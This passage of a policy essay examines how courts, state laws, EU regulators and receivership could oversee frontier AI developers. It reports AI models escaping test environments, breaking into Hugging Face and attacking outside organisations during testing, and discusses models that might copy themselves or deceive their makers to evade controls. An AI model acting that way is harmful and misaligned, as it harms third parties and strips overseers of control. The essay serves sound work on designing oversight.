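About one new version therefore comes out during a preliminary injunction fight, and seven to twenty during a full case. The last two rows are rough, because they apply recent rates to much longer periods, but the Google case can be checked against what happened. When the government sued in October 2020, OpenAI's best model was GPT-3 and ChatGPT was two years away. When Judge Mehta entered the final judgment in December 2025, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.1, and it released GPT-5.2 six days later.

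Counting model versions exaggerates the problem for some orders. An order to cut every test environment off from the internet would apply to the next model as well as the current one. An order that lists particular tests and passing scores would become outdated much sooner.

### The fast tools and their price

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order for 14 days and extend it by a similar period, or for longer if the defendant agrees. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, so a judge could order a halt of that length with some confidence that the company would survive it.

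The judge has to decide after a short argument and on very little evidence, mostly sworn statements. Cameo, which sells personalised celebrity videos, sued OpenAI for calling a video feature "cameo". Judge Eumi Lee heard argument for about an hour and promised an order within a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Inclined to Ban OpenAI's Use of 'Cameo' in Sora Suit* (2025). She issued a preliminary injunction three months after the hearing.

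OpenAI has argued before that a court order rested on thin evidence. In the dispute over the "io" name, it called iyO's claims "purely hypothetical" three days after the suit began (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fires Back at IYO's Bid to Block Use of Io Products*, 2025). The court issued an order anyway, and by July OpenAI was asking an appeals court to lift it (Konnath, *OpenAI Urges 9th Circ. To Ax Injunction In Trademark Dispute*, 2025). In November it was still arguing that the order was "based on guesses" about its future products (Atkins, *OpenAI Tells 9th Circ. TM Injunction Is 'Based On Guesses'*, 2025). A developer could make the same argument more strongly against an order based on what an unfinished model might do.

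That restraining order also lasted far longer than two weeks. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped 'Io' Name* (2026) reports that it was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI suggested keeping it and postponing the next hearing until January 2027. OpenAI could accept the delay because it no longer wanted the name. A company with 100,000 idle chips would insist on the two-week limit, and on a bond if the plaintiff were private.

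Florida has no 14-day limit, but a defendant who asks a judge to lift a temporary injunction is entitled to a hearing within five days. Judges there are reluctant to act before hearing the other side. In June 2026 a court in Pinellas County received an emergency motion and refused the same day to consider it without a hearing, according to Florida's Sixth Judicial Circuit Court's *Order on the Verified Emergency Motion for Temporary Injunction* (2026). Two months earlier, the appeals court that covers Highlands County upheld a similar refusal. Mize (2026), the judge who wrote the opinion, noted that the plaintiff could still notify the other side and schedule a hearing.

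A judge can also speed up the trial. Federal Rule 65(a)(2) allows the judge to combine the preliminary injunction hearing with the full trial, so that the parties present their evidence once. A federal judge in Florida appeared to be doing this in December 2025 in a dispute over a city council's censure of one of its members, according to The Palm Bayer, a local news site. Much larger cases can also reach trial quickly: Epic's trial against Apple began less than nine months after Epic sued, and the government's 1998 case against Microsoft reached trial in five months.

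But a judge who hurries can lose the time saved if the ruling is reversed on appeal. Judge Jackson ordered Microsoft's break-up 25 months after the government sued, without holding a hearing on remedies. An appeals court reversed the order, and the case did not reach a final remedy until November 2002, 54 months after the suit began. Hearing a few weeks of evidence on remedies in 2000 might have avoided some of that delay.

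Without such efforts, cases move slowly. Authors and The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 over its use of their work in training. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that in November 2026 Judge Stein had just accepted 56 briefs from outsiders and still had to decide whether that was fair use. Two industry groups challenged a Florida social media law in 2021 and won a preliminary injunction in about a month, but the judge set the trial for September 2026, according to the Ocala Gazette's *State News Briefs* (2025). When a case takes that long, a preliminary injunction can matter more than the verdict.

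### Stays

A stay suspends an order, often until the appeal ends. In federal court an appeal does not automatically suspend an injunction, so the company asks the trial judge for a stay and, if the judge refuses, asks the appeals court. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the court considers much the same four questions as for a preliminary injunction, but the company now has to persuade the court.

Apple obtained its stay in December 2021, a day before it would have had to allow links to outside payment options. The injunction took effect 28 months after Judge Gonzalez Rogers issued it. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about nine model versions in that time.

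California's state courts, where the nonprofits sued the five developers, have a different rule. An appeal automatically suspends an order that requires a defendant to change something, but usually not one that only forbids conduct. An order to rebuild test environments could therefore be suspended as soon as a company appealed, while an order to stop training, the nonprofits' most drastic request, might remain in force. The companies would argue that halting work already under way is a change, and they might persuade an appeals court.

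Refusing a stay can also harm the developer, which cannot recover three months of lost training if it wins the appeal. As a sensible compromise, the appeals court could suspend only the limit on training and leave in force the duties to report incidents and isolate test environments, which burden the company much less.

### Keeping an order up to date

The leading case on changing a decree is *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). A decree required the sheriff in Boston to give each inmate of a new jail a single cell. The number of inmates grew faster than forecast, and in 1989 he asked to put two in some cells. The trial judge refused, and the Supreme Court told him to reconsider under a more flexible test. The party seeking a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly and that the new terms suit the new circumstances. Changed facts can count if they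 make the decree much more burdensome, if unforeseen obstacles make it unworkable, or if enforcing it would harm the public.

Under *Rufo*, however, a party usually cannot rely on events that it expected when it agreed to the decree. Everybody expects AI models to improve, so a developer that signed a decree in 2026 could hardly claim that it didn't expect a much stronger model in 2027. The process is also slow. The sheriff waited two and a half years for the Supreme Court's decision, and then had to go back to the trial judge.

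Plaintiffs can also ask for tougher terms, but no AI plaintiff could wait as long as the government did in its case against United Shoe Machinery. The company had been under a decree for more than ten years, and competition might still not have been restored, so in 1968 the Supreme Court told a judge to reconsider the government's request to break it up.

Providing for updates in the original order is quicker, for example through a standing duty to report. The order might require a developer to notify the court 30 days before any training run above a set size, and to attend a hearing every month even if nobody has complained. The judge would then hear about a new model before the company trained it, and the plaintiffs would have time to object.

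Another is to make duties depend on what a model can do instead of what the company calls it. OpenAI already does this internally. According to OpenAI, it decided on August 7, 2026 that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability, and it therefore began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools, not just in training and tests. That change required no renegotiation, and a court order could work the same way, with stricter containment starting automatically once any model passed a named test.

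Lee's injunction in the Cameo case used a simple version of this. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) reports that it covers any confusingly similar name for any feature within Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI therefore could not avoid the injunction by changing a letter in the name.

Abilities are harder to define than names. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want a court to bar the company from developing "self-improving" models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Tuoi Tre News. In September, OpenAI had described how AI was speeding up its work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The states' condition might therefore already apply to everything OpenAI is building if "self-improving" is read broadly. If the term covers only a model that retrains itself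 with no human involved, the condition might not apply until it is too late.

### Do lawsuits work before judgment?

People who favour litigation can fairly reply that a case may change a company's behaviour long before it ends. The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations changed how OpenAI handled data for 136 days in 2025, though no court had found that the company infringed copyright. Musk lost his case, but the trial made public the safety committee's two formal requests to delay a model.

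OpenAI also gave up the "io" name during iyO's lawsuit. By May 2026 it had abandoned all its federal trademark applications for the name and was asking the judge to lift the injunction (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Seeks To Overturn Injunction In 'IO' TM Fight*). The lawsuit very probably contributed, since the restraining order had kept the name off the market for months, but companies also drop product names for other reasons.

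ChatGPT's parental controls are a less certain case. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. A week later, the company announced that it would introduce parental controls within a month, and it did. OpenAI said recent tragedies had prompted it to share its plans early, which suggests that the deaths and the publicity affected the timing. The statement does not show how much of that effect came from the lawsuit and how much from the news coverage.

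For the training pauses of 2026, hardly anything except timing points to Florida's lawsuit, and there were plenty of other pressures:

- OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, although the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to that incident specifically, according to Fortune (2026).
- Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down, just over a week before OpenAI's August announcement, as TechSpot reported.
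- Anthropic paused some training as well, and both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic's pause is the most useful comparison, because Florida had not sued Anthropic. A company could evidently decide to pause without that pressure.

A pending lawsuit can also make companies less open. The nonprofits' complaint cites warnings by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and by Elon Musk as evidence against their companies. A careful lawyer might now advise executives to say less in public about the dangers of what they are building.

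### Slow harms and sudden ones

A late order can still prevent much of the harm when that harm builds up gradually. Suppose that, without a court order, a chatbot's bad advice would hurt about the same number of teenagers every month for five years. An order after 21 months, the length of Musk's case, would prevent 65% of the harm, and one after 41 months would prevent nearly a third. Meta's settlement came 34 months after most of the states sued, but its time limits will apply to children who were too young for Instagram when the case began.

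A single irreversible disaster is different, because a court order issued afterwards can't prevent it. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model version carried a 1% chance of such a disaster. The chance that it had already happened would be about 7% after seven versions and 18% after twenty, so even a slow court would usually act in time to reduce the remaining risk.

But the risk may not be spread so evenly. Most of it could come from a single event, for example the first model that can copy itself to outside computers, or one theft of model weights. An order issued a month before such an event would be extremely valuable, but one issued a month after it might be nearly worthless. The plaintiffs would not know in advance when the event would happen.

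No judge could respond to such an event as it happened. The Doe order took three days, which is very fast for a court, but OpenAI gives its staff only 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A judge could make the 30-minute rule binding months beforehand, but somebody would still have to be on duty at three in the morning, understand the alert and have the authority to stop the training run.

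## Which institutions could supply what courts lack?

A government agency can keep technical staff on duty in a way that no court does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, staffs an operations centre around the clock and posts inspectors permanently at working nuclear plants. AI has no equivalent, but several institutions have some of the information, expertise, speed or power that a judge lacks, and most of them already work alongside courts.

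### Safety frameworks and incident reports

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Their main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and manage the risks of using new models internally. They must also send the state regular summaries of these internal risks. Both laws count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

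New York started with a stricter law. The original bill barred developers from deploying a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to BillTrack50. An early version of the statute, in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422*, allowed penalties of up to $30 million and "injunctive or declaratory relief". DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul thought the law imposed broad duties without enough detail, so she signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The final version, which she signed in March 2026, drops the ban and the injunction clause and sets much lower penalties.

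The table compares the final texts, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened |
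| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Injunctions | Only to protect whistleblowers | Not mentioned |

$1 million pays for 100,000 chips for five hours at $2 per chip per hour, so the fines alone will do little to deter a frontier developer.

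A judge could not rely on the incident reports either, because the definition of an incident is narrow. Stealing model weights or losing control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government could copy a company's best model without triggering a report. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, and OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the model had deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests, though plaintiffs could probably get a company's own copy in discovery.

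State attorneys general may be able to get injunctions under other laws, even though the AI statutes lack injunction clauses. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, and California's unfair competition law lets a judge forbid any unlawful business practice, so Attorney General Bonta could argue that breaking SB 53 is such a practice. A developer would reply that the legislature left injunctions out on purpose, since an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had included them. Bonta would probably win, because California's courts usually let plaintiffs use the unfair competition law to enforce other statutes unless the legislature has clearly forbidden it. New York's attorney general has a similar general power over repeated illegality in business but a harder argument, because the legislature there deleted an injunction clause from the AI law itself.

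### Holding a company to its own framework

Both laws allow fines for a large developer that does not follow its own published framework. This gives a judge a standard that the company wrote itself and would struggle to call unworkable. A judge could also compare several developers' frameworks. If four promise to isolate their test environments from the internet and a fifth does not, the fifth would have to explain why.

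A dispute in February 2026 showed how much depends on the wording of a company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model could also act on its own for long periods, and that this one could not. Bonta does not appear to have sued over it. A court could decide what the framework's wording means, since judges often interpret contracts, but whether the model could act on its own for long periods is a technical question.

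A company can also avoid breaking promises by making vague ones. New York's law is slightly stricter than California's on this point because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but neither law requires the state to approve the change. A judge could stop a company from weakening its promises during a case by copying the important ones into an order, which would bind the company even if its published framework changed.

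The only injunction SB 53 provides for protects employees who work on critical safety risks. A judge can grant it on reasonable cause to believe the company has retaliated against one of them, and it stays in force during an appeal. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention court-appointed monitors, so an order appointing one would have to extend the protection to reports made to the monitor.

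Congress may override some state AI laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would block state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require audits of leading developers twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on measures that would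 override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

If Congress suspended only state laws about AI development, Florida could still rely on its older laws against deception and nuisance. But judges in California and New York could no longer enforce the promises in the published frameworks.

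### Who could serve as the court's expert?

Government evaluators probably know more about testing frontier models than anyone else outside the companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute is part of Britain's technology ministry. Developers give both access to models, mostly under voluntary agreements. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A plaintiff's expert would rarely get the access needed to find such flaws.

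A judge cannot simply order CAISI to help, however. Under Rule 706, a federal judge may appoint only an expert who agrees to serve, and Commerce Department employees need permission to testify about their work. State judges have even less influence, because they generally can't compel a federal agency to act. The judge in Highlands County would need the cooperation of an administration that opposes state AI laws. The British institute could also refuse. The most realistic option may be to appoint a former employee of CAISI or the British institute.

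CAISI would also have a good reason to refuse. Developers show it unreleased models because they expect help fixing them, and they would show it less if the results could turn up in a lawsuit. Congress has dealt with this problem in aviation, where manufacturers and airlines help the National Transportation Safety Board investigate crashes. A federal statute keeps the board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. A similar statute for AI could keep CAISI's findings out of damages cases but let a judge use them to decide whether a company needs stronger safeguards.

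Private verifiers would be easier to appoint. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments should set the results they want and license private organisations to make AI companies achieve them. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let the attorney general designate such organisations and given the developers they certified some protection from lawsuits over injuries. The bill did not pass that year.

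Developers would choose their verifier, so verifiers that wanted business would have a reason to be lenient. Sellers of mortgage securities paid the credit rating agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. A judge could avoid this problem by assigning and paying verifiers, as the Gujarat experiment did. But verifiers would need licences first, because nobody currently certifies that AI evaluators are competent.

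The European Union has gone furthest in building a pool of neutral experts. In June 2026 it appointed a panel of 60 experts to support enforcement of its AI Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). When the Commission, the EU's executive body, hires an outside evaluator, it must consider any contracts the evaluator has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. American judges could easily adopt the same requirement, although it might rule out most candidates.

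### Speed and direct power in Europe

The Commission does not need to sue anybody before it acts. Its AI Office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains, and it gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. A case can go through four steps:

1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents and other information.
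2. If these are not enough, it can test the model or have independent experts do so, under the European Commission's *Article 92*.
3. The Commission can request safeguards, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. The result resembles a consent decree without a judge.
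4. It can fine a developer that broke the rules or refused a request up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

For a company with €40 billion in yearly sales, 3% is €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times the penalty for one violation in California.

An American judge would most want the rules on access. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers can ask for the model weights, the computers that run the model and everything the developer's own employees can reach. That would probably be enough to retrain a copy of the model and look for hidden abilities. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the testers were doing, so that the company could not prepare its next model for the same tests.

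In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is prima facie evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. A developer might challenge this power in court because it appears in procedural rules that the Commission adopted itself, while Article 93 of the Act only lets the Commission "request" that a company restrict a model.

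The powers have yet to produce quick results. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and Anthropic said that one of its models had attacked three outside organisations during testing. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, although the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission reaches preliminary findings, each company will have at least 21 days to answer them. The Commission may therefore take about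 as long to open a case as Florida took to ask for its injunction, but it was using new powers for the first time and may be quicker with the next incident.

The Act also may not apply to these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. The Commission's best answer is probably that the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks that arise from development. If the exemption applies, the Act will be as hard to apply to training as Florida's consumer law is.

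The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but even after a successful case, the developer could go on training it in California. Full enforcement for models on sale before August 2025 begins only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### How judges check a regulator

European judges become involved after the Commission has decided. A company has two months to challenge a decision before the EU's General Court, and the challenge does not automatically suspend the decision. The judges check whether the Commission followed the procedure, got its facts right, gave adequate reasons and stayed within its powers. On complicated technical questions, they usually intervene only if the Commission made a clear mistake. They have more freedom over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

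Microsoft tested this system in a dispute over the same kind of protocol information that the American technical committee dealt with. In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to give competitors the information. Microsoft asked the court to suspend the order during its appeal, but the court's president refused that December. In September 2007 the court upheld most of the decision but struck out a requirement that Microsoft pay for a monitoring trustee with independent access to its staff and source code, because the Commission had no power to delegate its investigation in that way.

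The judges did not have to design the remedy, learn how Windows servers exchange messages or decide whether the documentation was complete. They stopped the Commission from exceeding its authority, as an American appeals court had stopped Judge Jackson from exceeding his by using a special master. This division of labour suits AI well, because a judge can tell whether an agency considered the evidence on a model's hacking ability without being able to measure that ability.

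### Taking over a failing company

American bank regulators can take over an institution in a weekend, while the court in California's prison case took many months. On March 9, 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. California's regulator closed the bank the next morning and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which guarantees bank deposits, as receiver. By Monday customers had access to all their money. The FDIC offered the bank's staff 45 days of work at one and a half times their pay, and it sold most of the business to another bank a little over two weeks after the closure.

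Congress had removed in advance many of the obstacles that the receiver of an AI developer would face:

- Suppliers generally cannot cancel a contract just because the FDIC has taken over.
- The FDIC can draw on a fund that banks pay into, so it does not have to look for a lender.
- It can move the business to a temporary "bridge bank" that it controls.
- The bank can ask a court within 30 days to remove the receiver, but judges otherwise may not restrain the FDIC's use of its powers.

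The FDIC also prepares for bank failures. Examiners inspect banks for years before any fail, and large banks must file plans, often called living wills, for winding them down. Preparation did not prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors had noticed its problems but responded too slowly. The FDIC initially estimated that the failure would cost its fund about $20 billion.

Britain gives judges a larger role. Under special administration, a regulator or minister can ask a court to appoint someone to run an essential company. Bulb, an energy supplier with about 1.5 million household customers, ran out of money in November 2021 when gas prices soared. A judge appointed administrators within days under a law that Parliament had passed ten years earlier, and the government lent the company enough to keep buying energy. A competitor, Octopus, took over its customers at the end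 of 2022.

An ordinary insolvency administrator works mainly for creditors, but Bulb's administrator had to keep supplying energy at the lowest reasonable cost. A similar duty for AI could put safety ahead of the price a buyer would pay for the weights. The British rules for water companies go further, because a judge can put even a solvent company into special administration if it has broken its duties seriously enough. That is much closer to the case of an AI developer that has plenty of money but repeatedly lets its models escape.

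An AI version would need a statute with at least these parts:

- A trigger that somebody can check quickly, such as defiance of an order to pause or the theft of model weights.
- A plan, tested every year, that identifies who holds the administrators' keys, how to stop a training run and which services must stay on.
- A manager chosen in advance, with a small team that already has security clearances.
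- A rule that cloud companies must keep supplying the business.
- Money. The $6 billion that the hypothetical receiver needed for ninety days would take four years to collect if five developers each paid $300 million a year into a fund.

No detailed proposal of this kind seems to exist yet. The California bill vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require the Department of Energy to study ways to control superintelligent AI, including nationalisation. Neither bill included a plan for how an outsider would run an AI company immediately after taking it over.

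Banks are also easier to take over than AI companies. A bank's loans will still be there after a weekend takeover, and the FDIC mainly aims to pay depositors and find a buyer. The administrator of an AI company would have to prevent anyone from copying the model weights over that weekend, and then judge whether the models were safe, a judgment that planning can't replace.

### Specialist courts

A court can also gain expertise by adding specialists to the bench. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal hears cases in panels of three, usually with a lawyer in the chair and often with an economist or accountant as a full member. In October 2025 one of its panels ruled that Apple had overcharged British users of the App Store. It estimated that a fair commission would have been about 17.5% for distributing apps and 10% for handling payments inside them, instead of the usual 30%. Apple disputed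 the ruling. In *Epic v. Apple*, the American appeals court left Judge Gonzalez Rogers to set a reasonable fee without an economist on the bench.

A similar panel for AI might include a machine learning engineer and a security specialist. They could question the parties' experts directly and notice when a test did not measure what a lawyer claimed. But if one of these specialist members made a mistake in private discussion, the parties would have less chance to correct it, as with technical advisers. The tribunal was also not especially fast. The claim against Apple took about four and a half years to reach judgment.

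The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court deals with a different problem, secrecy. Its eleven judges, who also serve on ordinary federal courts, decide whether to allow certain kinds of intelligence surveillance, and they normally hear only from the government. Since 2015 they have had a list of outside advisers who can get security clearances, and the court is supposed to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question. In 2018, after hearing from such advisers, a judge on the court rejected the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans. An appeals court largely agreed the next year.

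These advisers could be useful in an AI case that involves classified work or attack methods too dangerous to publish. An adviser could read the secret evidence and argue against whichever side supplied it, the company or the government. Nobody played that part when the court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. A judge who heard only a developer's confidential account of an escape could be misled just as easily.

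A specialist AI court would require an act of Congress, and it is unclear whether there would be enough cases to occupy it. A chief judge could get part of the benefit now by assigning all of a court's AI safety cases to the same two or three judges, who would not need a new tutorial on the technology for each case.

### Joining the pieces under a judge

Suppose that Bonta sues a developer after repeated escapes from its test environments and that the company, facing a trial, agrees to a consent decree. A workable decree could borrow something from most of these institutions:

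1. Standards. The decree copies the company's most specific promises from its published framework and adds a duty to report any escape or theft of weights within 72 hours, whether or not anyone is hurt.
2. An evaluator. The judge draws one by lot from a short list of organisations with no recent contracts with the company. The company pays into a fund, and the evaluator gets the kind of access that the European rules allow.
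3. A duty team. The evaluator keeps an engineer on call day and night who receives the same alerts as the company's staff. On a few listed triggers, the engineer can pause the affected test or training run for 72 hours.
4. A quick hearing. The pause ends after 72 hours unless the judge extends it. The judge hears from both sides and from an adviser who has seen any secret evidence and whose job is to challenge it.
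5. A plan for defiance. The company files a sealed plan for handing its test environments and training systems to a named outsider, who takes over only if the company ignores a pause.
6. An end date. The decree lasts three years, and the judge can end it early if a regulator gains similar powers.

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's responders dismissed an early warning on June 27. Under the decree, an outside engineer would have seen the same alert and could have paused the evaluation that triggered it that day. The engineer might have made the same mistake, but two teams with different employers are less likely to both miss a warning than one team is alone.

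Without the company's consent, much of this would be vulnerable on appeal. The pause worries lawyers most, because an appeals court might conclude that the judge had handed a judicial decision to an engineer. A judge could reduce that risk by defining the triggers so precisely that the engineer only has to check whether one has occurred. The plan for defiance is weak because a decree cannot bind cloud companies that never signed it or create a fund to cover the company's losses. The adviser could see classified evidence only if the executive branch granted a clearance.

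### The case for a regulator instead

A critic could fairly reply that the decree creates a small regulator for one company, and only after that company has done something wrong and an attorney general has decided to sue. The company's competitors would carry on as before. What the duty team learned about escapes at one laboratory would probably stay under seal, although four others might have the same fault. When the decree ended, the team would disperse, and the next judge would have to start again.

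A permanent agency would avoid these problems. It could set one rule for every developer, collect reports of near misses from all of them and employ engineers for their whole careers. It could require safeguards before an accident and revise its standards without anyone filing a motion. Companies could still challenge its decisions in court, and judges are good at that kind of review, as in Microsoft's European case.

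The NRC shows how quickly a regulator can act. In March 1987 it learned that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty in the control room. About a week later it ordered the plant to shut down, and the first reactor did not restart until 1989. Florida took about four months just to ask for its injunction. But operators at Peach Bottom had apparently been sleeping on duty for months before the NRC found out, even though it had inspectors there. The NRC's critics also blame slow and expensive licensing for much of the decline in nuclear plant construction, and AI developers could face similar delays under a cautious agency.

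An agency can also come under political pressure. A president who wanted to win a race with China, or who liked one of the companies, could appoint people who rarely used their powers. Federal judges have life tenure, and a state attorney general can sue even if the president objects. This independence is the best reason to keep lawsuits available even if Congress creates a strong regulator.

The details of the statute would decide whether lawsuits like Florida's stayed available. In the power companies' climate case, the Supreme Court considered it irrelevant whether the agency in charge had set any limits yet. If Congress passed a bill like the Senate draft without expressly preserving state lawsuits, Florida's case could end the day the president signed it, months or years before the new regulator hired any inspectors.
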